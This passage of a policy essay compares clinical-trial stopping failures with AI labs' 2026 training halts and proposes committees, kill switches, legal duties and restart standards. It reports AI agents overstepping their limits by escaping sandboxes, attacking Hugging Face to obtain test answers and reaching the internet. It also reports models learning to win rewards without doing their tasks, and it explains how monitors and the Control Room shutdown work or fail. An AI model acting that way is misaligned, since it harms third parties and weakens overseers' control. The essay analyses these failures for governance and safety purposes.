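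Finding seven members with no ties to the labs may be harder than finding analysts. If each member judged correctly 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of seven would be right about 97% of the time. People who trained together and share friends tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. A committee could recruit some members from fields such as drug trials and nuclear safety. Several labs could also share one committee, as the vaccine makers did, but it would need strict rules to stop one lab's secrets from reaching another.

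The last common objection is that a committee would be too slow. Present arrangements are slow. A compulsory external review can end 37 days after the board receives a risk report, and METR published its view of the July models after 16 weeks. At 1.9 times the old pace, a lab makes about as much progress in 37 days as it used to make in ten weeks. An emergency meeting under the charter could produce a decision within ten days, equivalent to 19 days of progress at the old pace. If that was still too long, the charter could let any three members suspend the newest model's research work until the committee had voted, so a false alarm would halt that work for ten days at most.

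## Do organisations stop when they said they would?

A committee can find that a boundary has been crossed, but the people running the work still have to stop it. Clinical trials provide unusually detailed records of failures to stop, because officials investigate unexpected deaths and publish their findings. The three trials below were chosen as examples of failure, so they show how stopping rules fail but not how often.

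### A gene therapy trial that kept dosing

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of OTC deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver cannot clear ammonia from the blood. In September 1999 he joined a University of Pennsylvania trial of a modified cold virus that carried a working copy of the faulty gene. The investigators were looking for a safe dose and did not expect to cure anyone. They gave small groups of volunteers increasing doses, and the sixth group received about 300 times as much as the first. Gelsinger was the second person to receive the highest dose and died four days later.

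The protocol set grades of side effect at which the investigators had to stop and consult the FDA. After Gelsinger's death, the agency found that earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough to trigger that rule, and that the investigators had continued dosing. In 2005 the US Department of Justice settled a civil case against the university and a partner hospital. The department alleged that the toxicities should have ended the study, and that reports to the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and the ethics boards had misrepresented the clinical findings. The two institutions together paid just over $1 million and admitted no wrongdoing.

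Blood tests in this trial picked up the liver reactions, but the investigators did not stop, and the outside bodies that could have stopped them did not receive an accurate account. The earlier volunteers had recovered, which may have made the stopping rule seem overcautious. But a reaction that passes at one dose can kill at the next, so investigators who keep raising the dose have to take mild reactions seriously.

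### Fialuridine: a harm that looked like the disease

In 1993 researchers at the National Institutes of Health gave fialuridine, an antiviral drug, to 15 people with chronic hepatitis B. Earlier trials had lasted four weeks at most, while this one was meant to last about six months. In the 13th week a patient went into hospital with liver failure. The researchers immediately told all the others to stop taking the drug, but several kept getting worse. Seven patients suffered severe liver damage. Five died, and two survived after liver transplants.

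Here the decision and the action were prompt, but the measurement failed. Hepatitis B itself damages the liver, and a rise in liver enzymes can be a good sign, because it may mean that the immune system is destroying infected cells. A boundary based on those enzymes would have been hard to interpret. The damage from the drug also built up for weeks before anyone could see it, and continued after the last dose.

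An FDA task force reviewed the earlier trials and found deaths and illnesses that the drug had probably caused. The investigators had attributed them one at a time to the patients' existing diseases or to other medicines. In 1995 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, largely cleared the researchers, concluding that they could not have predicted the toxicity from what they knew. Both reviews can be right, because each death had a plausible explanation other than the drug, and the pattern might have emerged only if someone had been responsible for examining all the deaths together and had suspected the drug first.

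### Rennes: one more dose while waiting for news

BIA 10-2474 was an experimental drug that the Portuguese company Bial was developing for pain and other conditions. The contract research company Biotrial tested it on healthy volunteers in Rennes, France. In January 2016, six of them began taking 50 mg a day, more than any earlier group had taken repeatedly. On the evening of January 10, after five doses, one man fell ill and went to hospital. The next morning, Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose, then suspended the trial later that day. The man died on January 17, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms.

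France's social affairs inspectorate (IGAS) identified three serious failings. Biotrial had resumed dosing without finding out enough about the man's condition, had not told the other volunteers what had happened so that they could reconsider, and had waited until January 14 to alert the authorities.

The decider failed first, by acting without information that a phone call would have provided. The late alert was a separate reporting failure. Nobody knew on that Monday morning that the drug had caused the illness, so a rule that required proof would have allowed the sixth dose. A better rule would have suspended dosing automatically whenever a volunteer went to hospital, until a doctor had ruled out the drug as the cause. A day's delay does so much less harm than a dose of a toxic drug that even a small chance of the drug being responsible would have justified waiting.

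### July 2026: a halt with no ruling on the threshold

AI labs, which had halts of their own in 2026, can make the same mistakes. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents had escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment in which the company tests models, and that hundreds took part in the attack. They were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

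OpenAI responded by halting all use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time and let some resume under tighter controls. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed, while other research continued. OpenAI also deactivated one of the two models involved, an unreleased research prototype, and locked researchers out of it.

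An incident set off this halt, and OpenAI did not say that any threshold had required it. Nolan reported that several outside safety experts believed the incident may have crossed the "Critical" level for hacking, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development. The company had not confirmed or denied this by late July.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

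- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

The first ability requires success against many systems, so a single break-in cannot establish it. The experts had a stronger case on the second ability, because nobody had given the agents a plan and they combined an unknown flaw with stolen credentials to reach a real company's production systems. But OpenAI had not specified how well defended a target must be or how original an attack must be, so honest readers could disagree about whether the agents had met the definition.

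Only OpenAI had the authority to decide whether the rule applied, and deactivating the prototype made that question less pressing. When the company later rated Astra as Critical, it called Astra the first model to receive that rating, so it evidently never gave it to the July models. The riskier of the two July models was out of use by then, but the public never learned whether the rule had applied.

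The measurement also had weaknesses. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every run in which a model used tools, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI conceded in its technical report on the incident that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### August: Astra and the Critical level

The August halt comes closest to a test of a published threshold. On the night of August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. It thus placed the burden of proof on itself and acted on preliminary evidence, which the Rennes investigators had failed to do.

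The framework called for a halt to further development, but OpenAI paused only activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. On August 18, "a significant number" of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment research first in the queue.

OpenAI's posts attribute the decision to "we" and name no person or committee, though the framework assigns it to OpenAI's leaders. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay Astra's release. That wording suggests that OpenAI did not need permission to slow down or to continue.

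Work resumed in stages. OpenAI had also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, intended for future versions of Astra, and restarted it on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally rated Astra Critical and said that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. Because OpenAI announced both at once, it never publicly held that Astra was Critical and insufficiently safeguarded.

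OpenAI can reasonably reply that it took precautions 25 days before the formal rating, and that stopping compliant work as well would have added nothing. That policy is defensible for a model whose main danger is that it might break out of its test environment. But it differs from the policy OpenAI had published, and OpenAI alone judged whether its controls were good enough for work to continue.

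Its evidence included tests, modelled on the July attack, in which the easiest way to score well was to break into systems that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, tried to break in 56% of the time when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. This is a large improvement, but a model that passes a test based on the last failure may still fail in a new way.

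Sam Altman described OpenAI's promise more loosely than the framework does. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that he wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety". That is much easier to keep than a promise to halt at a set boundary, because nobody outside the company can show that it felt this way.

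### September: a 30-minute rule and a run that lasted hours

During the August pause, OpenAI adopted a small stopping rule that had most of the parts a complete one needs. If its monitoring system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system would page the safety, security and research teams. They had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and OpenAI expected them to pause the activity if they could not. The rule set out what would be measured, who would decide, how long they had and what they would do, including when they were still unsure whether the alarm was real.

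eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) told its readers that OpenAI would immediately halt a flagged process if the teams missed the deadline. OpenAI's own wording was weaker, since people can fall short of an expectation.

On September 20 an internal research model meant to work offline found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the run went on for another two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) report that the automatic shutdown failed. As in the gene therapy trial, the problem was detected but the response failed. If the alert belonged to the highest-priority class, the run lasted about five times as long as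 the rule allowed.

OpenAI then went well beyond that rule. After stopping the affected run, it decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: its safety case had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

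This is a rare public example of a safety case failing and work stopping as a result. But OpenAI had not announced beforehand that it would halt its most advanced training if this assumption failed. It decided to do so afterwards, and a company under more pressure could have kept training while it fixed the gap.

The condition for restarting was also public before work resumed, which was less clear in August. OpenAI would wait until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, in which people or models attack a system to find its weaknesses. It did not say how much red-teaming would be enough, or what result would keep the pause in place. On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI wrote that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

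OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models on October 1, with no internet access during frontier training, according to the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 (*OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*). That was 11 days after the incident, but the wider pause was somewhat shorter because OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the first run. The Jakarta Post reported the restart on October 24 in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

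The September escape came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run and nearly five weeks after it described its stronger sandboxes and monitoring. Kahn concludes that those measures were insufficient. They did shorten the time to detection, since OpenAI's own monitors caught the September model. Kahn also notes a claim by the research firm Transluce AI that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded when he wrote. If Transluce is right, the monitoring missed something more serious than a few queries to a chatbot.

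### Anthropic's partial pause

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The company had removed the models' hacking safeguards for testing, and an outside evaluator's environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in a test where it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

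Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes what the company stopped:

- outside hacking tests of unreleased models;
- its own hacking tests of those models, briefly;
- reinforcement learning on unreleased models in higher-risk environments, for several weeks.

Anthropic apparently continued the rest of its training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes a broader pause in training unreleased models, but Anthropic says it paused only training in the riskier environments.

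No published threshold required these pauses, and by then Anthropic had withdrawn its earlier promise to pause. The company told Axios that the pauses gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Testing resumed once Anthropic had a system that could block an escape before it happened and outside evaluators had agreed to stricter practices. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Like OpenAI, Anthropic did not say who had made the decisions.

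Halting the tests is also risky, because a lab that keeps training without testing for dangerous abilities won't know whether its models are gaining them. A long halt to testing would therefore require an equally long halt to training. This is a minor concern here because Anthropic's internal tests stopped only briefly.

The timing of the disclosure matters more, because rivals cannot respond to a halt they don't know about. In mid-August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Some of its training environments were probably on hold then, but the public did not find out until the end of the month. The hold did not contradict the statement, since it applied to particular environments and not to the models as a whole. Anthropic has since given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation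 of the July incidents, initially for eight weeks.

Anthropic had also halted work earlier in the year, before any public incident. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because it was creating them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and readmitted them only after repairs. Around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job. Those criteria were a restart condition set in advance, but the company has not published them.

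The freeze did not catch every fault. Anthropic found that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed an automated warning as a false alarm, which left faulty environments in use for longer. The fialuridine investigators made a similar mistake when they explained away one illness after another. To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree.

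### What made the labs stop

All four halts in the summer and autumn began within days or weeks of the evidence that prompted them. By comparison, METR took 16 weeks to publish its view of Anthropic's July models. The halts also contradict the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It is harder to establish whether a published rule caused the halts.

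| Halt | Trigger | Published rule that might have applied | What happened under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July 20 | Attack on Hugging Face | Halt development at the Critical level for hacking | OpenAI never rated these models Critical |
| OpenAI, from August 7 | Test results for Astra | The same | OpenAI halted part of the work |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | A model reached the internet | Pause flagged activity after 30 minutes unless the alarm is false | The run went on for hours, then OpenAI paused far more than the rule required |
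| Anthropic, August | Unauthorised access during tests | None that required a halt | Anthropic chose what to pause |

Only the August halt began with a measurement that a lab had said beforehand it would act on. The Hugging Face attack had taken place 18 days earlier and OpenAI was already tightening its security, so it might have imposed similar controls on Astra without any framework. But the threshold did make some difference, because OpenAI cited it when it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and placed Astra under its strictest security requirements.

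One case is also very little evidence. Suppose someone has no idea how often labs obey their halting thresholds and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Counting August as a failure would lower their estimate from 50% to 33%, with a 95% range from 1% to 84%. Counting it as a success would raise it to 67%, with a range from 16% to 99%.

Other motives could explain the halts equally well. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and their agents' break-ins had become international news. Nolan writes that the two labs seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing enough to lose customers. Anthropic's halts in February and April are evidence against the view that the halts were purely for show, since nobody outside the company was watching. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards,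 called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

The halts were also easier to accept because each responded to a fault that engineers could repair, such as a weak sandbox, a gap in the network or a flawed training environment, and the labs could expect to resume within weeks. OpenAI might reach its threshold for self-improvement with no embarrassing incident and no fault to fix. The only reason to halt would then be a measurement showing that its research was going extremely well.

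## What could make a lab carry out a halt, and when it may restart

A company whose research is going unusually well has little reason to stop just because it once said it would. Drug companies face a similar temptation, but an ethics committee or a regulator can stop their trials without their consent. No American agency has equivalent power over research inside an AI lab.

### What stands behind a trial's stopping rule

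In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board must approve a drug trial before it starts and review it at least once a year. If the board does not renew its approval in time, the trial must stop. The board can also suspend approval at any point if patients suffer unexpected serious harm or the investigators break its rules.

The FDA can itself stop a drug trial by imposing a clinical hold. Sponsors must report within seven days any unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. If the agency finds an unreasonable risk to patients, or has too little information to judge the risk, it can order a halt by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. A partial hold might ban only the highest dose. A full hold stops the whole study, and patients already taking the drug must come off it unless the FDA lets them continue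 for their own safety.

To restart a halted trial, the sponsor has to respond to every problem the FDA listed. The agency has 30 days to reply, and the trial stays halted until it agrees. By contrast, the sponsor of a new trial may begin 30 days after applying if the FDA has not objected.

In September 2020, AstraZeneca paused its Covid-19 vaccine trials worldwide after a British volunteer developed a serious neurological illness. The British trial resumed six days later with the regulator's approval. AstraZeneca could not use that approval to restart its American trial, which resumed on October 23, 47 days after the pause, once the FDA had reviewed safety data from all the company's trials.

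These powers depend on honest reporting. In the gene therapy trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger, the FDA learned too late that the investigators had continued past their own stopping rule. Four months after his death, it halted every trial at the institute that ran the study.

### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI can now carry out a halt faster than it could in September, when its automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including reinforcement learning, testing and data processing.

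凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how OpenAI's Control Room system stops a job. A monitoring model checks the other models' reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. This takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

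If Control Room breaks down, or someone tampers with it or switches it off, the software refuses all such requests until Control Room is working again. So an agent that wanted to keep its job running would gain nothing by disabling it. This protection covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's services for customers run separately and have their own controls, so the company could halt research without cutting off its customers.

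The system blocks model output, so it might not stop pre-training, in which a new model learns mostly from existing text. It also can't stop a stolen model running on someone else's computers. A person or monitoring model still has to order the halt, and this is the slow step when the concern is self-improvement, because measuring the speed-up can take months.

### Letting permission run out

A lab could also halt research by letting access to chips expire unless it is renewed, as an ethics board's approval does. Managers would assign chips to research on more capable models for 30 days at a time, and a monitoring committee would renew the allocation only after confirming that the lab was below its boundary. If the lab withheld data or the committee couldn't reach a decision, the chips would go back to serving customers. Managers who wanted to continue the research would have a reason to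 get the measurement done quickly.

Such a halt could take up to a month to begin, but it would cover pre-training. It would miss research a team had labelled as something else, and chips the lab rented under a separate contract. A cloud provider could enforce the limit from outside, although the largest providers also develop AI models or invest in the labs that do.

### Boards, notice periods and pay

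A halting rule is weak if the people it binds can change it without notice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the scaling policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company promises to publish a new version by the day it takes effect but sets no notice period, so it could drop a rule and, the same day, do what the rule had prohibited. OpenAI can wait up to 30 days after a material change to its Frontier Governance Framework before publishing the change, so the public might learn of a weaker rule only after the company had acted under it.

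A lab could make its stopping rules harder to escape by letting stricter rules take effect immediately but requiring 90 days' notice for looser ones. If its acceleration factor was doubling every year, the factor would rise by about 19% in 90 days. To avoid a halt at a boundary of 2, the lab would have to announce the looser rules while the factor was still below about 1.7, and employees and officials would have three months to object. With a notice period of 180 days, it would have to announce them while the factor was below about 1.4.

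The board could also repeal the notice period, unless the company put it in a document that is harder to change, such as its charter. Amending a Delaware company's charter takes a shareholder vote, but shareholders may be even more eager than managers to continue development. A contract with an outside body would be stronger, because the company could not change it alone. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, which covers its board committee's power over releases, shows that labs can make such commitments.

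Tying executives' pay to compliance gives them a more personal reason to comply. In 2024, after hackers breached its systems, Microsoft based a third of the individual-performance part of its top executives' bonuses on cybersecurity. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must recover bonuses that executives earned on financial figures the company later corrected, even if those executives did nothing wrong. A lab could similarly reduce or recover bonuses if its executives failed to carry out a halt.

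Losing a bonus may not deter an executive who owns many shares, though. If continuing the work raises the share price by 10%, an executive with $1 billion of shares gains $100 million, far more than a $5 million bonus. The penalty would therefore have to include some of the shares. It should also depend on whether the lab measured honestly and stopped when required, because paying executives to stay below the boundary would encourage them to underestimate the speed-up. Anthropic's scaling policy does not link pay to compliance. It provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether the company's decisions were sound.

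### What the law does with a published promise

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows SB 53. The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties, which labs can show they meet by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta declined but is still bound by the Act.

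| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What a lab publishes | A framework explaining how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks and handles incidents | Much the same | A summary where needed; the regulator receives the full framework |
| Use inside the lab | The framework must cover it, including the risk that a model evades oversight | Much the same | Covers development of models meant for the EU market, but probably not a model that never leaves the lab |
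| Can the lab rewrite its rule? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, if it records its reasons and informs the regulator |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Must the lab halt? | Only if its own framework requires it | Only if its own framework requires it | Yes, if the lab itself judges the risk unacceptable |

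A legal duty for companies to follow their own safety frameworks could make a voluntary stopping rule binding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies accountable. But a company can choose which document the law will apply to. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for California's SB 53, while its instruction to halt at the Critical level is in the older Preparedness Framework. The newer document contains no equally clear promise to stop developing a model, so California probably can't fine OpenAI simply for ignoring the instruction to halt. Anthropic similarly calls its scaling policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate documents.

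California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A lab that published a halting threshold its leaders never meant to follow might break that rule, whichever document contained the promise. A sincere promise that the lab later dropped would be much harder to challenge.

New York nearly banned the release of models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its legislature passed a bill containing the ban in June 2025, but amendments agreed with the governor removed it. According to CPO Magazine, an Illinois bill requires companies to report critical safety failures within 72 hours and to have outsiders audit their security safeguards every year. New York also requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Officials could learn from these reports that a halt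 was needed, but the reporting rules don't give them the power to order one.

The European code comes closest to a stopping rule. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they define levels of risk in advance. They must also record what would undermine that judgement. OpenAI accordingly promises in its framework to document "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A lab could list an acceleration factor of 2 among those conditions, which would give the regulator a specific promise to enforce. The European Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. The lab would lose customers, but it could still run its agents in California.

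The fines differ greatly in size. For a company with the minimum revenue that California's SB 53 covers, a $1 million fine is less than a day's sales. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. If that company expected to gain $100 million from one more month of work, the EU fine would deter it if the chance of having to pay was above one in six. A single California fine would not deter it even if it was certain to pay.

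### Investors and employees

Companies that sell shares to the public are liable for material falsehoods in their prospectuses, usually even if they believed what they wrote. American courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as merely possible when it has already occurred. A lab close to a threshold, as Anthropic was when it wrote its prospectus, therefore has to describe its position carefully.

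In 2022, almost four years after the first of two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft, Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the plane's safety. A similar case against an AI lab would probably also come too late to stop the work in question. And investors usually sue over losses, so they would have little to claim if a lab broke its promise and its share price rose.

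Shareholders would also struggle to win a lawsuit against a lab for keeping its promise to halt. Anthropic and the main OpenAI company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A board that halted research after an honest and informed review would be well protected in court. Shareholders could still vote to replace its members at companies where they have that power.

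Employees can reveal a broken promise much sooner. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal agency or a suitable manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

An engineer who trains models might not qualify for that protection, but California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report breaches of the law. This is a good reason to put a halting threshold in the framework that SB 53 covers, because if the lab ignored the threshold, the engineer could report a violation of the law rather than a disagreement about safety. In 2026, the Institute for Progress was still asking Congress to pass whistleblower protections for automated AI research.

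Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one recipient is an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer go to at least one board member. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns publicly. None of these measures stops a training run, and they depend on a person noticing the problem, which will become less likely as agents do more of the research.

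### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which makes Grok. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" here simply means AI, because that is President Trump's preferred name for it. The accord had four commitments but no dates. The companies have since agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

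| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

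None of these commitments requires a halt. The auditors don't have to finish by any set date, and a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the government task force overseeing them has no statutory authority. In October the task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but it can't fine a lab or close a data centre.

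The January standards are the best opportunity to add a stopping rule. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions protections against unintended access to systems, which would help contain a misbehaving agent. A company could also specify which measurement would halt its research on more capable models, and ask its auditor to check that measurement. But it could just as easily meet the deadline with standards that never require research to stop.

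Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government was considering making the accord legally binding. Even now, a company that publicly broke its pledge might face a case for deceiving consumers. The Federal Trade Commission has brought such cases against companies that broke their privacy promises, though these cases usually take years.

### Who should lift a halt, and on what evidence

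OpenAI and Anthropic both decided for themselves when to end their 2026 halts. OpenAI has written that whether and how to proceed with rapid self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", but it has not said who would make those choices. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, at least $84 million a year and the power to advise labs and senior officials directly. That power would be much weaker than a regulator's power to put a clinical trial on hold.

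Until a regulator has that power, the committee that finds that a boundary has been crossed could also approve the restart. It should have to answer a complete application within 30 days, as the FDA does, so that it can't prolong a halt by doing nothing. If it misses the deadline, the work should stay halted while the lab appeals to its board. The board would have to publish its reasons for overruling the committee.

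The acceleration factor cannot be the main evidence for restarting, because a lab that has stopped improving its models will soon measure a low rate of progress, however dangerous it would be to resume. The lab has to show that its safeguards could cope with the faster pace of progress after a restart.

OpenAI collected some evidence of this kind in August. While its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, it trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. The structured safety documentation it called for in September would in effect be a restart condition. But OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", so its documentation may fall short of that standard for some time.

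### Should restarting be harder than continuing?

If a lab halts at a boundary and restarts as soon as it gets a slightly better result, the improvement may be due to luck. Thermostats avoid a similar problem by turning the heating on at a lower temperature than they turn it off, so that small changes don't keep switching it.

Suppose a lab halts because its testers missed three or more of the 10 deliberately flawed models in the exercise described earlier. It then improves its tests and repeats the exercise with new flaws. The chance of passing depends on the restart standard and on how good the tests really are:

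| Restart standard | Tests catch 50% of flaws | Tests catch 70% | Tests catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 missed out of 10 (the original standard) | 5% | 38% | 93% |
| At most 1 missed out of 10 | 1% | 15% | 74% |
| At most 2 missed out of 20 | Under 0.1% | 4% | 68% |

Under the original standard, a lab whose tests catch only 70% of flaws has a 38% chance of restarting after one attempt and a 76% chance if it may try three times. Under the strictest standard in the table, three attempts would give it only about a 10% chance. But that standard would also fail a lab with good tests on its first attempt about a third of the time. This is acceptable if the exercise takes weeks, but less so if a failure means waiting another year. The committee should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the lab to explain each failure before trying again.

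A stricter restart standard also makes managers fight harder to avoid calling a halt, if they know it will be hard to end. This is another reason to take the decision to halt away from them, and to keep the restart standard demanding but achievable.

### What may continue during a halt

The FDA's approach to patients already taking a drug is a useful model. The halt covers everything except what the agency specifically permits. An AI lab's rule could permit security repairs, research on existing models and the tests needed for a restart. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work similar priority in August.

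A broad exemption for "safety research" would be easy to abuse because much of that research also makes models more capable. The rule could limit permitted work to, say, 20% of the computing power the halted research used. It could also forbid the lab from using the results to train more capable models until the halt ends, which would remove most of the reward for relabelling ordinary research. Urgent security findings should be exempt from the second restriction, since other labs and software makers may need them immediately.

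The model that prompted the halt should not produce the evidence for ending it, because the model might sabotage the tests. People and older models would have to do that work, which would probably take longer.

When the committee approves a restart, the lab should return to full speed in stages. Investigators resuming a paused drug trial can lower the dose or treat one patient at a time. A lab could begin with a quarter of its former computing power for a month, under full monitoring, and then apply for half. That month would also produce new data on how fast its research was moving. If its models improved much faster than a quarter of the computing power should allow, the committee could stop the work again before the lab was back at full speed.
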